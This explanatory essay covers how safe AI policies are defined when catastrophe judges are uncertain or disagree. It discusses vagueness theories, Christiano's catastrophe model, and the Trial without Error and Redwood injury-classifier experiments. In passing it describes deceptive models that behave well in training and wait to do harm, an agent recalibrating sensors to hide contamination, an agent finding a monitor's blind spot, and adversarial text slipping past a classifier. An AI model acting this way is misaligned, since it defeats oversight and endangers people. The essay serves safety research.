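# Defining safe AI behaviour when judges are unsure or disagree about what counts as a catastrophe

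## How a judge of whole histories defines a safe policy

In AI safety research, a safe policy is a rule of behaviour that keeps an agent's chance of causing a catastrophe at zero, or at least below some small limit. A formal definition must specify which courses of events count as catastrophes, which is hard to do with a formula. Researchers commonly use a judge instead. The judge is a person, program or panel that reads the complete record of what the agent saw and did, then decides whether it was a catastrophe. A policy is safe if its chance of producing a record that the judge calls a catastrophe is within the chosen limit.

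This definition works as long as the judge always has an answer. But sometimes a judge cannot say yes or no, or several judges disagree about the same record. Researchers have proposed several ways to handle these cases, and which policies count as safe depends on the proposal.

The running example is an agent that operates a town's water supply. It sets pumps, valves and chlorine doses, and reads pressure gauges, water-quality sensors and residents' complaints.

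### Policies, environments and histories

At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation. The full sequence of actions and observations is the history. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a clean version of the standard definitions. A policy π assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history so far. An environment μ assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given the history so far and the action just taken. Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives the probability of a history h of n steps:

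P(h | π, μ) = ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ P(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, π) · P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁aᵢ, μ)

Here aᵢ and oᵢ are the action and observation at step i, and hᵢ₋₁ is the history before that step. Suppose the water agent's policy is to flush an old main with probability 0.2, and flushing makes the pressure drop with probability 0.5. The history "flush, pressure drop" then has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the policy responds to a drop by closing a valve with probability 0.9, and closing it restores the pressure with probability 0.8, the history "flush, pressure drop, close valve, pressure restored" has probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072. The designer chooses the 0.2 and the 0.9, while the 0.5 and the 0.8 depend on the pipes.

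The policy should depend on the whole history, not just the latest sensor readings, because no simpler summary of the past is sufficient in a general environment, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. In the paper's example of a robot, the history contains all the sensor data it has received, every motor command and every packet it has sent over a network. A system that keeps learning while in use still has a single policy in this sense, because the policy already specifies how it will act after each possible course of experience. Testing such a system at one moment may reveal little about its lifetime risk. *Trial without Error* (2017) followed a learning agent that had already mastered the video game Pong, and found that its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

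Now add a judge J, with J(h) = 1 for "yes, this was a catastrophe" and J(h) = 0 for "no". A policy π is safe in environment μ if

Σ P(h | π, μ), over all histories h with J(h) = 1, is at most δ.

The risk limit δ is the highest probability of catastrophe that a safe policy may have. Whether a policy is safe therefore depends on the environment, the judge and the limit.

Much of the engineering literature uses a simpler judge. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, fix a set of safe states and call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never leaves that set. Their judge in effect counts any history with even one state outside the set as a catastrophe. As they note, this is stricter than a separate limit on each step. An agent with an independent 1% chance of failure each day has about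 a 97% chance of failing at least once in a year. One of their theorems shows that the whole run meets the limit if the average chance of failure per step is at most δ divided by the number of steps. For a 1% limit over a year of daily steps, that is 1 in 36,500 per day.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, also work step by step. They treat catastrophes as irreparable errors, assign each step a probability of avoiding catastrophe, and have the agent maximise the product of those probabilities, so that many safe steps cannot make up for one catastrophic step. A judge of whole histories can also catch harm that cannot be found in any single step. For example, arsenic in the water at a level that does no visible harm in a week may still raise cancer rates over twenty years.

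### Christiano's model

In May 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the judge at the centre of a model called "learning with catastrophes". By a catastrophe he meant an event too bad to accept even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. The agent works through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of its observations and actions and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the judge is an oracle that can say whether any transcript is catastrophic, including invented ones, so training can start before the agent acts in the real world. Once the agent is acting, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript from the real world counts as immediate failure. Christiano scored a learning method on the probability of such a failure, which is the quantity a risk limit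 caps, and on the total reward if no failure occurs.

The oracle in this model should mark a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible. The plausibility condition is needed because a tester who invents a transcript could include sensor readings that no waterworks would ever produce, and it would be unreasonable to fail an agent for mishandling them.

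The condition about decisions has larger consequences. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes, from deontological objectives, which score the agent's actions directly. In one of its examples, a coding agent maintains the software behind an energy grid and is rewarded according to the number of outages and the results of periodic simulation tests. An outage counts the same whether an earthquake or the agent caused it, but Christiano's oracle would mark only an outage that the agent caused. The oracle could also mark a history in which an agent stopped chlorinating the town's water to save money and, by luck, nobody was harmed that month.

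Judging decisions is harder, though, because the judge has to understand them. Christiano thought a human could do this for weak systems. A powerful system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to a human, so for powerful systems he wanted the judge to be a team of humans and AI more competent than the system being trained.

Christiano also assumed that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does (an assumption that readers soon questioned). Under this assumption, he described a simple way to harden a learner. The method searches over all possible environments and runs the agent in each. Whenever it finds a catastrophic transcript, it adds the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts again. The process ends if the learner is competent, but the search is exponentially large, so he suggested replacing it with an adversary,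 a second system that acts as the environment and wins if the transcript is catastrophic.

Both versions require the oracle to answer yes or no at every round. If the oracle is undecided about a transcript, the procedure does not specify whether to add the −1 or who won the game.

Could one drop the judge altogether? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, come close. They compare an agent's expected value V with two reference points. The baseline value V∅ is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the expected value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences, roughly a world without the benefits of past and continuing human effort. Performance is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

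V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

In the small grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance is catastrophic to degree 0.5 at 3.9 or below. This gives a precise scale for how much value an agent loses relative to the baseline. But it leaves open the degree at which "catastrophe" begins and takes the designer's preferences as given, so it doesn't resolve disagreements about either. The definition also applies to an average over everything that might happen, whereas a judge grades one history at a time. An agent that does a great deal of good in 99 runs and ruins the town in the hundredth could still average above the baseline, and would then not count as catastrophic to any degree.

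### Four reasons for a missing verdict

In one possible history, the water failed for nine hours and forty people reported stomach illness. A judge asked whether this was a catastrophe might not give a clear answer, or two judges might give different answers, for different reasons.

The facts may be unknown. For example, the record may not show whether the water or a virus made those people ill. In principle, laboratory tests would settle it.

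The word "catastrophe" may be vague. Suppose tests show that the water was to blame, and all forty recovered within two days. It is still unclear whether this was a catastrophe, and no further test will settle it. What an honest judge should then report depends on one's theory of vagueness.

Or the judges may hold different values. One may care most about the total amount of illness, another about the two dialysis patients the outage endangered. They can agree on every fact and on the need for a sharper definition, but still want different definitions.

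Finally, a judge may be wrong, as when a tired reader misreads 40 as 400. The record can also be false. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agent could steer towards conditions in which harm is recorded as not having occurred. For example, an agent running a water supply could recalibrate the contamination sensors so that they record no contamination.

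People who label data for AI systems run into much the same list. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers with annotation experience, and arrived at five sources of trouble. Four of them correspond closely to the reasons above. "Impossibility" means that the data lack the needed information, "ambiguity" that the instructions do, "subjectivity" that the answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs, and "error" that the annotator did not follow the instructions. (Their fifth, "identity", covers labels from the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI system standing in for people whose preferences the project wants to learn.)

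It is useful to sort disagreements by cause because the remedies differ. Retraining annotators can reduce errors, but it doesn't help when an item lacks the needed information. Harvey and colleagues cite managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when widespread disagreement more likely pointed to a faulty task. They also discuss giving the same person the same item again later, a check that few teams use. A random slip should often disappear on the second reading, while a difference in values should mostly remain.

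Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions for both ambiguity and subjectivity. That advice seems harder to accept when the label is "catastrophe", because an instruction to count any danger to dialysis patients as one would raise agreement by adopting one judge's view.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports an analysis of two datasets of human preferences, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were purely due to error. These figures are not about catastrophes, so the exact share should not be applied to them, but they are a reason not to assume that the dissenting judge is mistaken. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) also allows that one item may have several correct ratings. In that case, how researchers collect and combine human ratings affects which automated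 judge appears most accurate.

Formal safety theory does not always separate the reasons a judge might be unsure. Bengio and colleagues treat harm as an event that either happens or does not, and they assume that the system's probabilities over rival theories of the world capture any ambiguity about what harm means. With enough data of the right kind, those probabilities concentrate on the true theory, provided that it was among the candidates. This approach suits the question of whether the water or a virus caused the illness, but it is much less suited to whether forty mild illnesses make a catastrophe, because that question may have no true theory for the probabilities to concentrate on.

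### The water-supply example

Suppose the town's water agent runs for a year, and that year has four possible histories. In the three bad histories, the agent's decisions caused the harm, so a judge of decisions and a judge of outcomes both have something to assess. Judges A, B and C each give every history a score between 0 (clearly not a catastrophe) and 1 (clearly a catastrophe). The designer is choosing between policies P, Q and R.

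| History | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Chance under P | Chance under Q | Chance under R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean running | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 97% | 99.5% |
| Short outage | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Long outage with illness | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 3% | 0 |
| Mass poisoning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |

The judges agree completely about the top and bottom rows. This is realistic enough, since Marklund and colleagues observe that almost anyone would call some real-world courses of events catastrophic, such as the loss of everything that human activity has built up over history. A, B and C also rank the four histories in the same order, but their ratings of the middle two differ by as much as 0.5 for the short outage and 0.6 for the long one. C gives the short outage the same rating that B gives the long one.

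All three judges put policy R's chance of catastrophe at 0.5%, so anyone with a risk limit can accept or reject it despite the judges' disagreement elsewhere. P and Q never poison anyone, but everything that can go wrong under them falls in the two rows where the judges differ. We also can't tell from the scores why the judges differ. C might have scored a short outage 0.6 because C believes the hospital lost pressure, uses the word "catastrophe" broadly, is especially concerned about the frail, or misread the log.

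## What theories of vagueness tell a judge to report

Suppose the town has 20,000 people and bad water could kill any number of them. A year with no deaths is not a catastrophe. It also seems that one extra death can never turn a year that was not a catastrophe into one that was. Together these claims have an absurd consequence:

1. 0 deaths are not a catastrophe.
2. For every number n, if n deaths are not a catastrophe, then n + 1 deaths are not a catastrophe.
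3. Therefore 20,000 deaths are not a catastrophe.

This is a sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap. The usual version adds grains of wheat one at a time. The argument about deaths also works in reverse, starting from 20,000 deaths and concluding that a year without deaths was a catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for a sorites argument: a series of cases ordered on the scale that decides whether the word applies, steps that seem too small to matter, and a word that applies at one end of the series but not the other. Moral words meet these conditions as easily as "heap" does. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, mentions how many lies an honest person may tell and how much blood one may take from somebody without doing wrong.

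One could set a fixed threshold, say 50 deaths. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought it was worth giving up vague words to keep logic simple. Most philosophers of vagueness want an account of the word as people use it, and most of them reject premise 2, though for different reasons. They wrote about words, not judges of AI systems, so the last column of this table is an inference from their views.

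| Theory | What is wrong with premise 2 | What a judge should report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemicism | It is false, because one extra death does make the difference at some number that nobody can know | A probability |
| Supervaluationism | It is false, but there is no particular number at which it definitely fails | Yes, no or undetermined |
| Degree theories | Each step is very slightly less than true, and the shortfalls add up | A graded score between 0 and 1 |

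(A few degree theorists accept the premises as nearly true and fault the reasoning instead.)

### A sharp line that nobody can find

Epistemicists hold that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Williamson (1997) argues in *Précis of "Vagueness"* that a claim about a borderline case is either true or false, but we cannot know which. On this view, there is an exact number of deaths at which catastrophe begins.

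Williamson thinks the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but nobody can survey all that use, and nobody knows how the boundary follows from it. Knowledge of a vague matter also needs a margin for error, so a judge can know that 60 deaths are a catastrophe only if 59 deaths are one too. A judge who says "catastrophe" exactly at the boundary is therefore right by luck, and judges can know only the clear cases.

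A judge would then naturally report a probability. If a judge is sure that the line falls somewhere from 1 to 100 deaths, and finds every position equally likely, the judge should give 40 deaths a 0.4 probability of being a catastrophe. If Williamson is right, there is a "true theory" of harm, as Bengio and colleagues' method requires, but further evidence would not help the method find it. Nor could anyone check the judge's probabilities, as they can check a weather forecaster's against the weather, because nobody will ever learn where the line is.

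Epistemicism keeps classical logic and the ordinary principles about truth, which Williamson considers an initial advantage over its rivals. Even its supporters grant that it is hard to believe, though, and the main complaint is that it seems to multiply mysteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that unknowable boundaries depend, by an unknowable function, on unknowable patterns of use.

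### Truth on every way of making the word precise

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, treats vagueness as a gap in meaning that a decision about language could close. Each admissible way of closing it is called a precisification. One precisification of "catastrophe" might start at 30 deaths and another at 70. Starting at 15,000 would be inadmissible, and so would counting 40 deaths but not 41. Roughly, Fine's view, called supervaluationism, is that a sentence is true if it is true on every complete precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. A judge who followed it would answer "yes" for 5,000 deaths, "no" for zero, and "undetermined" for 40.

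Premise 2 is false on this account, because every precisification has some number at which it fails. That number differs between precisifications, so nobody can point to the death that made the difference. To critics this looks like the sharp line again, and it is odd that "there is a number where catastrophe begins" is true when no claim of the form "it begins at 37" is true. Supervaluationists answer that "catastrophe" would be precise only if one could truly say of a particular number, "this is the line".

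Fine's best argument concerns links between borderline cases. Take a blob on the border of pink and red that is also borderline small. "The blob is pink and red" is false, since no way of sharpening the words makes both apply. "The blob is pink and small" is merely unsettled. Both sentences join two unsettled claims, so the status of the parts cannot fix the status of the whole. (This is trouble for three-valued truth tables, which compute the whole from the parts.)

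Fine calls such links penumbral connections. It may be undetermined whether the short outage was a catastrophe, and also whether the long one was. Yet "if the short outage was a catastrophe, so was the long one" is true on every precisification that respects the order of the harms. A judge who just writes "undetermined" beside each history leaves out that information.

A harder problem is that "undetermined" has unclear boundaries too. If no exact number of deaths turns "no" into "yes", it is hard to see why an exact number should turn "no" into "undetermined". Fine accepts that there are borderline cases of borderline cases. The three-way verdict replaces one questionable boundary with two, although a mistake at either is less serious than calling a catastrophe harmless.

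### Truth by degrees

Degree theorists hold that a claim can be partly true. Smith (2008), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, argues that an accurate theory of vagueness must allow this. According to Williams (2011), Smith starts from the idea that a word is vague when claims applying it to very similar cases must be very similar in how true they are. Forty deaths and forty-one deaths should therefore get nearly the same score. This is attractive in a judge, since a yes-or-no verdict has to change at some point between two nearly identical cases.

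In the most common version of fuzzy logic, "if A then B" falls short of full truth by however much less true B is than A. Suppose "n deaths are not a catastrophe" goes from wholly true to wholly false in 100 equal steps as n rises. Each step of the sorites is then 0.99 true, which is why each looks fine, but 100 of them together lead to a falsehood.

Fine's example of a blob on the border between pink and red is a problem for truth-functional degree theories. If "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each 0.5 true, and a conjunction takes the lower of the two values, then "the blob is pink and red" is 0.5 true when it should be false. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington avoids this by using degrees that behave like probabilities, which she calls verities. Decock and Douven (2017) give her definition of verities as degrees of closeness to clear truth. Two claims that exclude each other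 can each have a verity of 0.5 while their conjunction has a verity of 0.

Edgington's treatment of the sorites resembles the preface paradox, in which an author is confident of every sentence in a book and equally confident that the book contains a mistake. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, asks whether that likeness supports a degree theory. Edgington also denies that verities are new truth-values. She suggests that verities and plain truth and falsity are two non-competing descriptions of one phenomenon. *Verities and truth-values* rejects this suggestion.

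Edgington doesn't say what verities derive from, so it is unclear why one should be 0.6 and not 0.55. Decock and Douven point out this gap and try to fill it by deriving verities from the way our concepts relate to one another. A second difficulty seems worse for a catastrophe judge. Two reddish patches may differ in hue and brightness so that neither is redder than the other. Forty mild illnesses and two endangered dialysis patients may be impossible to rank in the same way, but a single score has to put one above the other or make them equal.

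Reporting a number also doesn't commit a judge to degrees of truth in Smith's sense. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, defines the degree to which a claim is true as the share of precisifications (he calls them sharpenings) on which it is true. If 40 deaths is a catastrophe on 60 of 100 equally weighted precisifications, the degree is 0.6. A supervaluationist can therefore report a graded score in the same form as other judges' scores.

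### Four meanings of 0.6

Judge B gave the long outage with illness a score of 0.6. This may be a probability, meaning B thinks there is a 60% chance that it was a catastrophe. It may be a degree of truth, for example because the claim holds on 60% of precisifications (ways of making "catastrophe" precise). It may be a severity, meaning B has no doubts and judges the harm to be 60% as bad as a full catastrophe. Or it may be a share of votes, if "judge B" is a panel of five and three members said yes.

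Suppose the agent finds contamination near an old main and can close the main, leave it open, or flush it in sections.

| Option | Mass poisoning | Long outage with illness | Clean running | Chance of catastrophe if the outage counts | Chance if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Leave open | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Flush in sections | 10% | 50% | 40% | 60% | 10% |

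The designer wants the lowest chance of catastrophe, and treats all catastrophes alike.

If 0.6 is a probability, the overall chances are 60% for closing, 50% for leaving open, and 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40% for flushing. The agent should flush. If 0.6 is a severity, the outage is a lesser harm and only the poisoning is a full catastrophe, so the agent should close the main and bring the chance to zero. If 0.6 is the share of judges and the designer uses the majority rule, under which a history is catastrophic when more than half of the judges say so, the outage counts. The agent should then leave the main open. (That is an ugly result, and it comes from treating an outage and a mass poisoning as equally bad once both are "catastrophes".)

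If 0.6 is the share of precisifications, leaving the main open is best on 60% of them, closing it is best on the other 40%, and flushing is best on none. One could still choose flushing by averaging across the precisifications, treating their shares as probabilities, but philosophers dispute whether that makes sense.

The ambiguity is easy to miss because some rules give the same result on both readings. A designer who minimised average severity would get 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for the three options, the same figures as on the probability reading, and would also flush.

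### Precisifications as a panel of judges

A complete precisification classifies every history as catastrophic or not, which is all the formal definition of safety requires of a catastrophe judge. The set of precisifications is therefore a kind of panel. Fine's standard for truth, that a claim must hold on all of them, matches the unanimity rule, under which a history counts as catastrophic only if every judge says so. A weaker standard, that a claim need hold on only one, matches the veto rule, under which a single yes is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the weaker standard to the logician Stanisław Jaśkowski and gives its modern name, subvaluationism. A borderline claim is both true and false under this standard.

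In practice the unanimity rule treats "undetermined" as no, and the veto rule treats it as yes. Williams mentions a moral argument that leads to the veto rule. Many people think that if it is wrong to bring about an outcome, it is also wrong to risk bringing it about. One might extend this to say that it is wrong to bring about a situation that is not determinately free of the outcome.

The match between precisifications and people is imperfect. Fine admits only precisifications that respect the meaning of the word, but a panel may include somebody who misread the log, and under the veto rule that one person can reject a history. Two people with different values may also each think the other draws the line in the wrong place, a conflict that has no counterpart among precisifications.

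The designer also has to choose whether to apply the unanimity rule to each history or to the policy as a whole. Suppose the risk limit is 1%, and a policy has a 2% chance of an outage that endangers dialysis patients and a separate 2% chance of widespread mild illness. One judge counts only the danger to the patients as a catastrophe, and the other counts only the widespread illness. Each finds a 2% chance of catastrophe, so both call the policy unsafe. But if the designer applies the unanimity rule to each history, neither history counts as a catastrophe, and the policy passes with a risk of zero. Similarly, in supervaluationism, "P or Q" can be true on every precisification although neither P nor Q is. This conflict cannot arise under the unanimity rule if the judges rank the histories alike, as A, B and C do in the running example, because every history that the judge with the fewest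 catastrophes counts is then one that the others count too.

### Choosing when it is indeterminate what matters

Williams studies choice under indeterminacy through a science-fiction case. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine. Omega will come out, and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha can make Omega rich by paying a small sum now.

| Alpha's choice | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
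| --- | --- | --- |
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If the machine instead gave Alpha an ordinary 50% chance of surviving, investing would be worth 0 on average and refusing −40, so he should invest. When his survival is indeterminate, Alpha already knows all the underlying facts, and there is no probability to assign to each column. Investing is best on one precisification and refusing is best on the other.

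Williams develops two rules. Under "Caprice", an act is permissible if it is best on at least one precisification. "Randomize" adds that the agent should choose among such acts at random, in proportion to the share of precisifications that favour each. In the water case, an agent following Randomize would leave the main open with probability 0.6, close it with probability 0.4, and never flush. Williams accepts that these rules exclude compromises. He thinks a doctor whose patient is on the border between life and death may give the expensive treatment or none, but not the cheap, mediocre one, because it is best on no precisification. An epistemicist doctor, who would treat the case as ordinary uncertainty about whether the patient is alive, might well choose the cheap one.

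The philosopher Adam Elga raised the most troublesome objection. Suppose someone offers Alpha a few dollars, worth +1, to make the same choice in five minutes. If Alpha knows that he will then choose at random, waiting is worth +56 if he is Omega and −94 if he is not. Investing now is better if he is Omega, and refusing now is better if he is not, so the rules forbid waiting, even though it seems harmless.

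Williams agrees that Alpha should wait, and offers several repairs. In the most ambitious one, Alpha assumes that his later choice will be rational, whatever rationality requires. He expects to invest later on the precisification where he is Omega and to refuse on the other, so waiting is worth +101 on the first and −89 on the second. Waiting is now best on both. When Alpha acts, he makes up his mind and drops the precisifications on which his act was wrong. Dropping them also stops him from investing and then selling the investment back at a certain loss.

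The answers of a judge who decided in this way would depend on the order of the questions. Williams imagines 99 borderline shades between red and orange, with 100 places to draw the line. If the shades were death tolls, a judge who met the 91st toll first would have a 9% chance of answering "not a catastrophe". A judge who had worked up from the lowest toll, answering "not a catastrophe" ninety times, would have only ten possible lines left. Nine of those would give the same answer for the 91st toll, so the chance would be 90%. An adversary could exploit this by raising the harm a little at a time. Williams is cautious about whether people behave like this, since they often reverse their last few answers after switching.

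Williams set out to show how choosing inconsistently could be rational, not to prove that it is the right response, and he does not claim that all indeterminacy works alike. In his later survey he finds no consensus on how indeterminacy should enter moral deliberation. Bales (2017) gives a counterexample to two existing accounts of when an indeterminately permissible option is worth choosing, and proposes two others. For safety, random choice looks like the weakest part of Williams's proposal. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule keeps the first step, setting aside options that are best on no precisification, but then picks the remaining option with the best worst case. Williams suggests that such a rule might describe what an agent must do to avoid the charge of recklessness.

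In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams argues that choosing between conflicting values is a case of choosing under indeterminacy. If so, an agent torn between minimising total illness and protecting the frail should not compromise between the two either. However, his argument concerns values held by one agent. When one judge cares about total illness and another about the dialysis patients, both may be decided, and treating them as one undecided person requires a separate argument.

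## Keeping a yes-or-no verdict and drawing the line cautiously

The simplest way to deal with an unsure judge is to keep the verdict binary and count every doubtful history as a catastrophe. If the judge cannot decide whether nine hours without water and forty illnesses were a catastrophe, the answer is yes. This fills the gap in Christiano's training procedure, because an undecided transcript now goes into the training data with a reward of −1 and the adversary who produced it wins the round. A judge still has to decide where "no" turns into "not sure", but a mistake there mostly costs usefulness. (An epistemicist could see the rule as putting the working line safely below the true one, wherever that is.)

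### The case for two verdicts

If every history either is or isn't a catastrophe, a policy has a definite probability of causing one, and there are good methods for dealing with small probabilities, such as bounding them through testing. A policy with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per run would complete 3,000 independent runs without a catastrophe only about 5% of the time, so a tester who sees 3,000 clean runs can be 95% confident that the chance is below 0.1%. Ordinary classifiers also train on binary labels.

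Comparing the harm from each kind of error can justify caution. Suppose a classifier assigns a history probability p of being a catastrophe, blocking a harmless history does harm c, and letting a catastrophe through does harm m. Blocking is better when pm > (1 − p)c, or equivalently when p > c / (c + m). If a missed catastrophe is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the designer should block any history with a probability above 1/501, or about 0.2%. This method requires calibrated probabilities, and someone has to decide how much worse a missed catastrophe is than a false alarm.

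The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* relies heavily on the verdict being binary. The center, a group that does theoretical work on AI alignment, wants to estimate the chance that a model M, given an input x from a distribution D, suggests an action that a catastrophe detector C would flag:

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

The group likes this target because it is mathematically well defined. In principle, one could estimate risks too small for any test to find. Suppose the detector flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once, and the chance of being extreme in each respect is 1 in 100. If the 20 are independent, the chance of a flag is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. In the group's experiments so far, methods for estimating such risks had not beaten a standard sampling technique.

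The Alignment Research Center sets two requirements for the detector. It should have a reasonable chance of catching anything we would consider a catastrophe, and it should be possible to find a useful model that almost never sets it off. Counting doubtful cases as catastrophes makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

The second demand matters because the center wants to tell a benign model from a deceptive one, which behaves well in training and waits for an opportunity to do harm. A deceptive model might slip up in training once in a million runs. If harmless but puzzling actions set off the detector once in ten thousand runs, the false alarms would hide the slips. The first demand need not be met fully, since a detector that catches one slip in a hundred can still reveal a difference between the two models. But the detector fails if it has no chance of recognising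 certain catastrophes and the deceptive model knows which ones they are.

The center admits that nobody yet knows how to build a detector that meets both demands. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine the stronger one's proposals. The weaker system would get extra time and could question the stronger one, run its own experiments, and flag whatever it did not understand.

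Researchers who agree on using a yes-or-no verdict still draw the line in different places. The center regards destroying all life on Earth as catastrophic, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as merely undesirable. Christiano's example of a catastrophe was a speeding car that hits a pedestrian, and *Trial without Error* also counts hitting pedestrians as catastrophic.

### Leaving the word undefined

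*Trial without Error* leaves the definition of a catastrophe to a human overseer, who counts an action as catastrophic if it is unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. The overseer watches the agent and replaces each such action with a safe one before it takes effect, which produces a yes-or-no label for every step. A classifier called the Blocker then learns to imitate those decisions and takes over permanently.

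The researchers wanted the Blocker to miss nothing, so they accepted false alarms. They describe setting its cut-off very low at first, so that it blocks a lot, and then raising it until the agent can learn its task.

They tested this on three Atari video games, with about four and a half hours of human oversight in each. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent played well and caused no catastrophes. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001. An early Blocker for this game had failed badly because the agent could score more by dying and replaying the first level, and it eventually found a corner of the screen where the Blocker did not detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death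 rate by a factor of 20.

This is good evidence that a cautious binary judge can work when the catastrophe is simple. We can learn little from it about doubtful cases, because the researchers defined the catastrophes in advance (in Pong, moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen) and two of them acted as the overseers. The amount of labour may also be a problem. In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes at 0.8 seconds per observation took about four hours, because the untrained agent attempted one in every 166 observations. It would have taken 110 days with an agent that already avoided the danger and attempted one in every 100,000.

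### Redwood's injury experiment

The fullest test of the rule that "unsure" counts as catastrophic is a project that Christiano proposed and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the project, which used a language model to continue fan fiction. Given three sentences of a story, the model had to add a fourth without introducing an injury to any character, with injury standing in for catastrophe. A second model, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence from 0 to 1. If the score was above a cut-off, the system discarded the sentence and generated another.

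The team counted a sentence as injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would expect. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death both counted. Labellers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure".

Redwood built in caution at several points. When a text's labels tied, the team used the most injurious one, so "Yes" took priority over "Unsure" and "Unsure" over "No". A staff member's label overrode the others. The team then trained the classifier to treat every "Unsure" as a "Yes". They also looked for the lowest cut-off that would not noticeably reduce the quality of the stories. Human raters compared filtered with unfiltered sentences, and a 50% preference for the filtered ones would mean no loss of quality. The team required the lower end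 of the 95% confidence interval to stay above 48%.

The resulting cut-offs were between about 0.0017 and 0.0021, so a score of about 0.2% was enough to reject a sentence. The team trained four classifiers, each on one more type of adversarial example than the last: examples contractors wrote by hand, automatic paraphrases of those examples, and rewrites contractors made with a tool that suggested word substitutions.

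| Classifier | Cut-off | Injurious texts missed, of 2,447 | Harmless texts rejected | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.00174 | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| With handwritten attacks | 0.00208 | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| With paraphrases | 0.00174 | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| With tool-assisted attacks | 0.0018 | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The test set had 100,033 texts. The last classifier rejected roughly ten harmless texts for every injurious one, and readers hardly noticed a difference in quality. About 1 in 37,000 of the texts it accepted was injurious. On these figures, the benefits of drawing the line cautiously seem to outweigh the drawbacks.

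However, the test did not use the cautious rule. Because of a miscommunication with the labelling company, test labellers had no "Unsure" option. Two people labelled each text and a third settled disagreements, so a majority decided whether a doubtful text became a "Yes" or a "No". The first two disagreed on 391 texts, or 0.39%. This is more than a hundred times the number of misses, so the miss count depends heavily on how the third labeller voted.

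The missed texts show the same problem. Between them, the classifiers missed four different texts, and the researchers called only one clearly injurious. In another, a character tells Logan that he "didn't look so good" last time, which probably means Logan was hurt or ill, though he may have been drunk.

Disagreement was much more common on the adversarial examples, at 10.2%. As training went on, the average time contractors took to find one with the tool rose from 13 minutes against the baseline classifier to 26 minutes against the last one. But the examples they found tended to be borderline, such as a sentence implying that a character's father had died earlier. Because there was no "Unsure" option, many such texts went into the test data as a plain "Yes".

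Not all the remaining failures were borderline. One of the researchers, using the same tool for about an hour, got a sentence past the classifier in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, September 2022) describes another such death, which took around 40 minutes to find and scored 0.10%, below even the cautious cut-offs. Ziegler wrote that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that Redwood's original announcement had been too positive.

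Ziegler does not blame the contractors, who were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, and so wrote text that barely met the definition. Under a binary verdict, an adversary gets the same credit for a hint of an old wound as for a graphic death, and the hint is easier to get past the classifier. Widening the catastrophe class to include doubtful cases probably makes this worse, because it adds easy targets.

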